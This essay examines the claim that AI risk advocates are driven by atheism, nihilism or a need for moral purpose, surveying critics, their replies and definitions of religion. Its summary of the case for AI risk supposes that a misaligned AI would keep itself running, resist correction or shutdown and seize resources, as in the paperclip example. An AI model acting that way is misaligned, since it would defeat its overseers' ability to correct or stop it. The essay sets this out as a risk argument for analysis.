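# The claim that AI risk advocates are driven by atheism, nihilism and a need for moral purpose

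## What AI risk advocates argue and what is said of their motives

AI risk advocates argue that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that people should prevent this. Critics often call them "doomers". Some of these critics focus on the advocates' motives more than on their argument. They say the advocates are atheists who lost what religion used to provide, drifted towards nihilism (the view that nothing is right or wrong, or that life has no meaning), and found a new moral purpose in the danger of AI.

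The belief concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how one might come about through a machine that improves its own design, with each improvement making it better at making the next. Futurists use the term "technological singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. The novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" because he found that extrapolation broke down when he tried to imagine a world with minds greater than ours.

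Several overlapping movements take part in the dispute. Rationalists try to reason better about large questions, and many of them gathered around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Effective altruists apply a similar method to ethics and charity to find the ways to do the most good. Many people in both groups were debating the risks of AI long before the public was, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think the risk of extinction is small or worth taking. Their best-known faction is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The Italian futurist Giulio Prisco explains in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024) that the name began as a pun on effective altruism.

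Yudkowsky is the most prominent AI risk advocate, and critics usually target *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. But the worry has spread well beyond these circles. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He became concerned through academic research, not through any of the movements above.

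### The case for AI risk

Advocates put their case in many ways, and no one text has official standing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in five steps. The futurist David Wood gives a list of seven points in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Boiled down, the case has four premises:

1. AI will exceed human abilities.
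2. Great intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
3. Present methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its makers want.
4. An AI with the wrong goals could resist correction and prevail.

If all four are true, then anyone who builds a superintelligence by present methods puts everyone's life at risk.

For the first premise Wood argues that the brain runs on the laws of physics, so nothing in principle stops engineers from reproducing what it does. He is more cautious about dates. Expert denials do not impress him: in 1902 Lord Kelvin, the leading physicist of his day, told a reporter that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success, and seven years later Louis Blériot flew the English Channel. (The story shows that a confident "never" can be wrong. It is no help with "when".)

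Philosophers call the second premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any goal. Wood observes that clever people are not reliably good, and that builders who destroy an ant colony to put up a shopping mall bear the ants no malice. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan whether he denied the thesis, Caplan (2016) found most of the wording too full of jargon to judge but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has known Yudkowsky since the 1990s, grants in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that one could in theory pair a brilliant mind with a stupid set of values, but denies that this happens in practice. He points out that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. That is some evidence that intelligence and compassion go together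 in animals, though mammals also rear their young, and a machine has no such history.

Most of the technical disagreement is about the third premise. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat because his food did too. It is hard to state a goal that we would be happy to see fulfilled exactly as stated. Modern AI adds a further difficulty because developers do not write down an AI's goals. They train it by gradually adjusting a vast number of internal numbers until its outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced creatures that want other things, such as ice cream.

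Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, because evolution can act on a brain only through the genome, whereas training acts directly on every part of the network. They think training is more like raising a child, and children mostly absorb the values they grow up with. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and fixed it. An AI risk advocate can accept all of this and still ask whether methods that work on an AI too weak to resist them will keep working on one strong enough to resist.

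The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an AI's final goal is, certain intermediate goals will help it get there, including staying in operation, keeping its present goal and acquiring resources. A person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is therefore in the way. In Yudkowsky's example, which Caplan reprints, an AI built to make paperclips doesn't hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms it could use. If the AI is much more intelligent than its makers, it will probably anticipate their countermeasures. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that engineers have to get the goals right before the AI is strong enough to win, and that they will get no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change will be so abrupt. They note that Microsoft would be hard for anyone to shut down and yet cannot conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through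 a similar middle stage, in which people can still notice problems and correct them.

As worded, the premises support only the conclusion that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and consider extinction nearly certain. Goertzel has complained for years that they move too quickly from saying extinction is possible to saying it is inevitable. His complaint is fair against their stronger conclusion, but it does not apply to an advocate who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty and thinks that is enough to justify concern.

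These four premises don't mention God, the meaning of life or the character of the person arguing. A Catholic or an atheist could accept or reject all four. Religion may still give someone a reason to doubt the first premise, if they believe that mind cannot be reduced to matter, and Wood takes some trouble to answer people who hold this view. That disagreement is about minds rather than anyone's motives.

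Advocates also warn of a simpler path to catastrophe, such as malicious people using AI to design a pathogen. This would not require superintelligence, and critics who compare the fear of AI to a faith rarely seem to be thinking of this risk.

### The charge, step by step

Critics tend to make the charge in one breath. It contains at least four separate claims:

- AI risk advocates are mostly atheists.
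- Atheism left them without meaning in their lives.
- AI doom supplies what was missing: a god (the superintelligence), an apocalypse (extinction) and a mission (preventing it).
- Therefore other people should discount the fear.

The first three are about people. Only the last has any bearing on AI.

Surveys can show whether most AI risk advocates are atheists, but it is much harder to show that atheism left them without meaning, since that is a claim about cause and effect in the lives of people whom the critic has mostly never met. The philosopher Émile Torres makes this claim about a group of seven movements, for which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. The movements range from transhumanism (the project of transcending the limits of body and mind through technology) to longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral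 priority). Torres and Gebru believe this bundle is behind the race to build advanced AI. In a passage that the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan quotes in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres traces the bundle to a set of twentieth-century atheists who decided that their lives "lacked the meaning, purpose and hope provided by traditional religion". Torres has some personal authority here, having left an evangelical upbringing for transhumanism and found that it filled "a religion-shaped hole", but this is only one person's experience. Brennan replies that Torres treats a set of separable opinions as a single creed, and that an effective altruist may well worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

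The claim about a god, an apocalypse and a mission combines two ideas. The first is that beliefs about AI resemble religious beliefs in content. Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture and visions of AI catastrophe to the last judgment. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in 2026, describes a pattern common to many old prophecies of the end: a corrupt world, a warning to prepare, then a time of tribulation. The second idea is that AI doom is a substitute religion, a secular belief that does for its members what religion did. The resemblance does not establish this. A forecast of nuclear war also contains a warning and a tribulation, but it may offer no comfort to the person who makes it.

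Thelot concludes that warnings about AI are a lesser concern for policy because they resemble earlier predictions of apocalypse. This also assumes that a belief with this sort of origin is probably false or at least untrustworthy, which critics rarely state. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim only by how someone came to believe it.

Torres has pressed the comparison with religion harder than almost anyone, but does not dismiss the danger of AI. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the present AI race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and thinks the believers are dangerous because they might succeed.

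Some of the religious language in this debate criticizes reasoning rather than motives. Barnett and colleagues call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares "theology", meaning that it consists of long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal beings, with nothing in it that anyone could test. They warn readers against dismissing the two men as religious leaders. The strength of their objection does not depend on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are religious.

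### Who is a Singularitarian?

Critics make this claim mostly about "Singularitarians", a word whose meaning has changed. Mark Plus, a member of the transhumanist scene of the early 1990s, coined it for people who believed in the idea of a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted it to mean something more active and, according to the Alignment Forum, asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it.

The suspicion that Singularitarianism is a religion or cult is about as old as the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". It describes the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event. Yudkowsky welcomed people who took it for the Apocalypse of their own faith, as long as they kept quiet about it. When a member of a mailing list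 joked that year that the believers should be called "Eliezerarians", he replied, "This is not a cult."

In 2000, Yudkowsky was not yet an AI risk advocate. He knew that a superintelligence might take humanity apart for its atoms, but he thought the best chance of survival was to create one as fast as possible. He argued that delay would condemn people then living to die of old age, and that bans would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Accelerationists say much the same today. He had also once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, which comes close to denying the second premise. He changed his mind in stages. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on the work that the Singularitarians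 had existed to speed up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted the word "Singularitarian" for himself in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that some writers now use it for anyone who predicts a singularity, even if they don't welcome it. This broader meaning is useful to critics. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, made an early version of the charge in *Future of AI 5* (2016). He wrote that unbelievers have to come to terms with the finality of death, and that he had begun to suspect that some, whom he called "Singularians", had not. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan names Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the rich men now attached to some version of the singularity idea.

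AI enthusiasts are mostly people who build AI or fund it. The hope of living forever may explain why unbelievers among them were drawn to AI, but it doesn't explain why other people expect AI to kill everyone. Torres answers that the hopeful and the fearful want the same paradise and differ only over how to reach it. There is some truth in this, though Hinton is harder to fit into the account. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that life from Earth should one day fill the stars, and Wood, who calls himself a singularitarian on his business card, accepts more or less the whole case for AI risk.

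One might expect Singularitarians of the hopeful kind to turn the charge on the fearful ones. None seems to have done so in full. Alan Kazlev comes nearest, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay in the same journal issue as Prisco's. Kazlev speaks of "us cosmists, singularitarians, accelerationists, and techno-utopians" and sets out to explain what drives the doomers. His answer is mass hysteria, a Western civilisation that has lost faith, and a "very materialistic" picture of reality. But the lost faith is faith in progress and the Enlightenment, and he never mentions atheism or nihilism. He even finds one of the doomers' errors, the notion that only human beings can be moral, in the Abrahamic religions too. (The orthogonality thesis does not need that notion. An AI might be perfectly capable of morality and still have other goals.)

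*Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church*, an interview with Danaylov (2012), presents Prisco as a singularitarian who does not believe in the singularity. Prisco blames politicians and the media for spreading fear of AI to control people and take their money. In *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), his Mindplex review of Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls Yudkowsky's admirers a fan club or "personality cult". He takes the charitable view that Yudkowsky reversed his own position because he thought it over and changed his mind, and declines to discuss other explanations. Goertzel, who once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, says he has no doubt that Yudkowsky believes his message, but thinks the message is wrong.

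## Who makes the charge, and against whom

People who want opposite things from AI make the charge in nearly the same words. Some critics of the AI industry aim it at everyone who expects superintelligence, whether they welcome or dread it. Accelerationists and their political allies aim it only at people who would slow AI down. Writers who take religion seriously see a displaced faith, but disagree about whose side that puts them on. The critics also disagree about which motive to blame.

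### Critics of the whole industry

Neil Lawrence's "Singularians", described in *Future of AI 5*, include both people who are hopeful about AI and people who fear it. In his account, their day of judgment has two possible outcomes, a heaven of immortality through "brain uploading" and a hell of death by robot. His suspicion about unbelievers and death makes this a version of the claim about atheism, but he does not mention nihilism. His evidence is that the public debate about AI puzzled him until he assumed there was a faith behind it. (He then found that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had published much the same idea a year earlier.) But an assumption can make a debate easier to follow without being true, and Lawrence doesn't quote any of the believers about death.

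Lawrence worried that stories about killer robots were distracting the public from data and privacy. He called privacy the keystone of our protection against algorithms. The AI company DeepMind had made agreements with the Royal Free hospital covering the data of 1.6 million patients, and he thought it should have been more open about them. His complaint about priorities is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether the people who worry about superintelligence are religious. He also assumed that human-level AI was far off, which was easier to believe in 2016, when the field's great success was AlphaGo, a program that played one board game.

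Horgan used to find the believers funny. In 2008, as the token sceptic at one of their conferences in San Jose, he thought them "too smart to worship God, so they worship tech". By October 2025 he was scared. ChatGPT had surprised him, and several of the richest believers had grown close to President Trump. He relies on *More Everything Forever*, a book by Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are feasible or desirable, and what the people who promise them really want.

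Horgan's own answer is money, power and more life. He thinks effective altruism gives the billionaires "intellectual cover", because it lets them say they are working for our descendants in the galaxy. This differs from the accusation about a need for moral purpose, because someone who uses altruism as a cover doesn't need it for comfort. Horgan is also talking about people who build or fund AI, and hardly mentions those who think it will kill everyone. He would like scientists and engineers to work on the problems of people alive today.

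Émile Torres makes the fullest version of the charge. Torres writes that twentieth-century atheists who lacked meaning or purpose invented, in words that Asterisk quotes, "a new, secular religion, in which 'heaven' is something we create ourselves". Torres thus attributes two of the three motives to them, atheism and the need for purpose. Nihilism appears only as the emptiness they were trying to escape.

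Torres and Timnit Gebru offer mostly historical evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a eugenicist, and Torres and Gebru argue that the prejudices of eugenics persist in all seven movements. Torres then traces the influence of these ideas on AI companies. According to Religion News Service, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start the company. Anthropic, its main rival, began with money from backers tied to effective altruism.

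These facts about influence show that the movements matter to anyone who wants to understand the AI companies. They are much weaker evidence about motives. If the founders of transhumanism did want a replacement for heaven, a programmer who read Yudkowsky fifty years later may have wanted one too, or may simply have found the argument convincing.

Torres (2025) also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares, in an article for Truthdig, of using concern about AI safety to hide a radical transhumanist agenda. Yet Torres, the best-known critic of the AI risk advocates' faith, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what the advocates want. Accelerationists who borrow Torres's account of the advocates' motives have to leave out what Torres concludes from it.

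More critics of this kind appeared in the autumn of 2026, and most of them criticized the people building AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why we are betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". Her first example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors depended heavily on the claim that the industry is close to creating superintelligence. She says the believers see building superintelligence as quickly as possible as a moral imperative. She thus attributes the motive of moral purpose to the people rushing to build AI rather than to risk advocates.

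Creative Good's *The cult* (2026), a newsletter on Anthropic's stock-market flotation, repeats a remark from the *New Yorker* that people in Silicon Valley say, without irony, that they want to build a "machine god". The same *New Yorker* article describes a group in northern Vermont that wants to save the world from AI. The group has Buddhist practices and a charismatic founder, who tells members to cut off contact with the outside world. They live somewhat like a sect, but they already have a religion, so the story about atheists who lost theirs does not obviously fit them.

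Not every secular critic wants more done about AI. In an essay for Just Tech that treats AI doom as one more prophecy of the end, Ruby Thelot thinks the warnings are interesting mainly as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This motive differs from atheism, nihilism and a need for moral purpose. If the anxieties are ancient, religious believers presumably had them too, so loss of faith cannot be their cause.

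### Replies to Torres

In Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts that atheists look for purpose but sees nothing sinister in it. Brennan writes that people who expect no justice from God and no afterlife have sought meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

The example helps Brennan less than it seems to. Berkowitz (2025) recalls in *A Bulwark Against the Cult of Power* that the philosopher John Dewey and more than thirty other signatories of that manifesto announced a "new religion" made from "the materials of the modern world", so Torres could cite the same document. Brennan answers that if a community working together for a better world counts as a religion, then "I'm all for religion". That addresses the suggestion that searching for purpose is shameful, but it doesn't settle whether people who have found their purpose in a danger can still judge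 soberly how large it is.

Brennan's other objection, which has more to do with AI, is that people pick and choose among the seven movements. Some accept that AI is dangerous but reject the idea that a huge population of worse-off people could be better than a small population of better-off ones. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Torres suggests that longtermists care about AI for the sake of trillions of people who do not exist yet, but Brennan points out that longtermists mostly expect dangerous AI well before 2100. Nobody has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Anyone who thinks AI may kill us all within thirty years will worry about it, whatever they think of the far future. Brennan concludes that the real dispute with Torres is over facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

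That goes slightly too far, since Brennan also admits that the TESCREAL label has a use. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen want opposite policies, but both assume that the human mind is not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would first notice that both parties believe in elections. Andreessen didn't mind the label, and Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that his Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList". Brennan put more weight on the differences when speaking to Religion News Service in 2026, saying that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while safety advocates think it could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt.

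Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the same reporter that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that do not fit it. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Torres and Gebru attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answered that the concept is fairly new and that people use it more and more. Torres also defended the polemics, saying there is good reason to be "a bit upset" about a movement so "outrageous, dangerous, often racist, yet powerful".

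Torres's answer is fair enough about tone, but Torres does not address the point about history, which is the one that matters here. If a good deal of AI research developed without any of the seven movements, their history can't explain why people in the rest of the field are worried.

### Accelerationists and their allies

Andreessen has made the charge since 2023, and only against people who want to hold AI back. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. (The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups had reason to favor a ban on alcohol.) He explained the Baptists' concern about AI risk as a cult, and compared it with the millenarian sects that have long expected the end of the world.

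His evidence is the believers' resemblance to older sects and how extreme some of their proposals are. Separately from the cult comparison, he argues that a machine is not alive and doesn't want anything. If that were right, it would be a serious objection to the fourth premise of the case for AI risk, that an AI resists correction because of its goals. An advocate would reply that a chess program has no desires either and still captures its opponent's queen.

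Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. According to Asterisk's summary, he believes that people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of sick and starving people whom AI could have helped. In April 2026, on the day of an attack on Altman's home, he wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for what their followers do, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Here he used the word "cult" to assign blame for a crime, and the word doesn't imply atheism, since most cults have been religious.

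A far larger audience heard about AI doom that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building the technology sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solnit (2026) quotes the post at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* and calls the builders "worshippers of machines" in her subtitle. Some readers took the post for an industry publicity stunt, which Solnit attributes to distrust of anyone who works in the industry. By 10 September, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, was asking why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not.

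Coxon told Bret Baier on Fox News that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", because an arms race would be disastrous. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, concluded that he wanted governments to regulate AI at home and abroad, and to slow it down.

Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, made the charge on Fox later that month. His host, Jesse Watters, summed up the believers' motives in his own terms, and Lonsdale largely agreed. Going along with a host's summary commits a guest to less than writing the same thing himself, so it would be unfair to quote Watters's phrases as Lonsdale's.

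Lonsdale also suspected a coordinated campaign. Smith (2026) reported in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, on the conservative site RedState, that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. This gives Lonsdale's suspicion some support, but hiring a publicist is not evidence about anyone's religion or that they are insincere.

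Watters had his own reason to take up the subject. Tesfaye (2026), in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, counts him among four Fox hosts who were pushing back against conservative hostility to AI. Data centres near people's homes had become an issue in the midterm elections. The word "atheist" comments on the psychology of people who warn about AI, but it also suggests to churchgoing viewers that those people are unlike them.

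Many of those who want to restrain AI are exactly their sort of people, though. In Dallas that September Lonsdale debated Joe Allen, once the "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*. Allen spoke of children "deranged by these technologies" and called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". The headline in Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* leaves little doubt about who won. And nobody could accuse Pope Leo XIV of atheism when he called for regulation of AI. Peter Thiel, another founder of Palantir, accused him instead of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", as Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports. (One can want AI regulated without expecting it to kill everyone, so neither man need be an AI risk advocate. But a theory about the motives of people who want AI slowed down ought to have something to say about them.)

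This version of the charge clearly has a policy motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. The funds call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had blamed money rather than faith. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, had paid for a worldwide campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap needs explaining, but the two countries also differ in their politics, press and recent economic growth, and the poll can't be used to work out how much of the gap Open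 Philanthropy's grants produced. Sacks's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's, because people who believe the world is ending would warn others without being paid.

### A displaced faith

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, sides with the accelerationists on policy but talks like a religious critic. In a 2025 *New York Times* interview, he said Silicon Valley's secularists are "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart" with artificial general intelligence. He names atheism as the motive and comes closer than Andreessen to saying that losing God causes belief in superintelligence. He offers no evidence about any particular person.

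In the same interview, Sankar said that AI companies use predictions of doom, by which he meant mass unemployment, to raise money, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’*. Fear of mass unemployment can lead investors to buy shares in AI companies, but it is harder to see how a company would raise money by warning that its product may kill people, including its investors. *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (Bolt, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Sankar was calling AI doomerism as a whole science fiction.

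Geoff Shullenberger offers better evidence in his *Washington Post* essay, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026). He begins by observing that engineers used to work on how to do things and left it to others to say what was worth doing. With AI, he argues, the industry turned to ultimate ends, and it now produces prophecies, heresies and false messiahs. He compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State where one religious revival followed another in the early nineteenth century, and likens Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to feuding splinter sects.

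His main evidence is something Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, that the pursuit of superintelligence was "the Interim Meaning of Life" and a "temporary definition of Good". These critics rarely quote a leading AI risk advocate on what gives life meaning, and this quotation is the best evidence any of them has for the motive of moral purpose.

But Yudkowsky wrote this when he still wanted to hasten superintelligence. If he needed a purpose, he already had one, and when he changed his mind he had to give it up, along with his plans and his reputation for being right. A need for purpose explains his early enthusiasm well, but it explains his later fear only if he kept the need and swapped one mission for another. That may be so, but we would see the same change if he had noticed a mistake.

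Catholic writers have also taken up the idea. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in *Crisis Magazine*, Sammons (2026) borrows Torres and Gebru's acronym and describes the movement as "an ape of Catholicism". His target is the Silicon Valley elite driving the AI revolution. He dislikes the movement because he sees it as a bad copy of Christianity, whereas Torres dislikes it partly because it resembles Christianity.

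AI risk advocates can use religious language too. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (Remmelt, 2025) relays a report that Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that AI developers are "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Within about a year of each other, Sankar and Miller used the diagnosis of a displaced faith to support opposing policies. Sankar blamed godlessness for the belief in superintelligence and opposed the alarm, while Miller blamed it for the building of superintelligence and called for a holy war.

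The diagnosis is also very easy to make. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), a scholar of religion uses "eschatology" for any set of beliefs about where things are headed and what that implies for the present, and counts political optimism as one. AI risk advocates certainly have an eschatology in that sense, but so does anyone whose expectations about the future affect what they do now.

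### Who says "nihilism"

"Nihilism" is the rarest of the three accusations, and people on both sides make it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen lists deceleration and depopulation among the enemies of technology, calling them a "nihilistic wish" of the elites for fewer people and less energy. He is criticizing a broad class of opponents, including people who want the economy to stop growing.

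Indifference to human survival is a poor description of AI risk advocates, who want to slow AI because they think it would leave no people alive. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". One may think him mistaken or fanatical, but he seems unlikely to be indifferent to human survival when he talks about little else.

The looser sense of the word fits some of his opponents better. Effective accelerationists declared on an early website that "we have no affinity for biological humans". In a summary of one 2025 article, Torres makes a similar accusation without using the word, describing powerful figures in Silicon Valley who see humanity as a transitional species whose time is almost up. None of these people is a nihilist in the moral sense. Andreessen, for example, talks about blood on people's hands, and a moral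 nihilist would have no reason to object to that.

### What the two sides argue about

Most disagreement about AI risk is about AI itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed 491 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and settled the final version. The premises were sorted into current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

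The corpus held 1,943 relevant conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classified 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and her co-authors paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same speaker, and got 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. They then compared the frequency of each kind of disagreement with the frequency of that kind of premise in the arguments.

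| Kind of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AIs could repair the damage done by a bad one.

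The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and neither argument concerns anyone's motives.

If AI risk advocates were nihilists, or wanted something from the future that other people don't, the two sides would probably divide over values more than they do. The podcast is weak evidence on that point, because hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that they don't mind extinction, and it is no evidence on whether the pessimists started out looking for a purpose. Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced them in private, and make no claims about why anyone argues as they do.

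## In what sense concern about superintelligence could be a religion

Someone who calls concern about superintelligence a religion may mean that it resembles what religious people believe, that it gives people a purpose and a community as a religion does, or that it descends historically from a religion. Critics shift between these meanings, but none of them implies the others. The weekend descends from the Sabbath, but people who take it off need not be observant. A football club can give its members much of the purpose and community that a parish does without anyone mentioning God. A novelist can invent gods that nobody prays to.

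These claims also require different evidence. Comparing two texts can show a resemblance. Showing that a belief functions as a religion requires knowing something about the lives of the people who hold it. A claim about descent requires historical evidence of how the idea passed from one group of people to another.

### What counts as a religion

Scholars do not agree on a definition of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* sorts definitions into two main families. One family, the "substantive" definitions, goes by the content of the belief. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed "belief in spiritual beings" as the minimum definition. That leaves out forms of Buddhism that have no gods, so later scholars widened it. The psychologist William James defined religion as the belief that there is "an unseen order" and that our highest good lies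 in adjusting ourselves to it. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack wanted to include the Dao but exclude nations and economies, so he required a religion to involve something that we cannot observe and that is not the product of anything we can observe.

Superintelligence fits these definitions badly. It would be a physical machine built by engineers, so it fails Schilbrack's test outright. James's definition suits some accelerationists better than it suits AI risk advocates. Those accelerationists believe in an order to adjust to, because they think technology has a direction of its own and that we would do well to go along with it, whereas AI risk advocates think we should refuse.

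"Functional" definitions of religion classify a belief by what it does for people, regardless of its content. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich counted any dominant concern that organizes a person's values. Concern about AI can meet either definition for some people. Some rationalists have jobs, friends and donations that are all tied to preventing extinction. Effective altruists who take the movement's best-known pledge promise to donate at least a tenth of their income until they retire, which closely resembles a tithe.

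But these definitions cover almost anything that people care about together. The encyclopedia lists nationalism, Marxism, atheistic forms of capitalism and fans' devotion to celebrities, and notes that one scholar might count white supremacy as a religion and another might count anti-racism. A political party meets Durkheim's definition if its members canvass together, honor the same dead leaders and feel that they owe one another something. Environmentalism meets Tillich's for anyone who bases decisions about what to eat, how to travel and whether to have children on the climate. Classifying them as religions doesn't show whether the party's budget figures are correct or how fast the ice is melting. If a scholar defines religion by its function and then finds it in every human culture, that result is, in the encyclopedia's words, "not a discovery but a product of one's definition". Much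 the same is true when someone uses these definitions to find religion among AI risk advocates.

Under a functional definition, whether a belief counts as a religion also depends on who holds it. One person may build their life around a forecast that another considers one of many things that could go wrong. So the question of whether AI doom is a substitute religion can be answered only for particular people and groups.

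Some definitions of religion require both content and function. The historian of religion Bruce Lincoln lists four requirements: talk about matters beyond the human and the temporary that claims the same transcendent standing for itself, practices connected with that talk, people who build their identity on it, and institutions to manage those people. The AI risk movement arguably has the last three. It lacks the first, because advocates present their case as an argument that could be refuted, and many people on LessWrong try to refute it. Critics who say that nothing could refute it are accusing the advocates of arguing badly, but people can argue badly without claiming transcendent standing for what they say.

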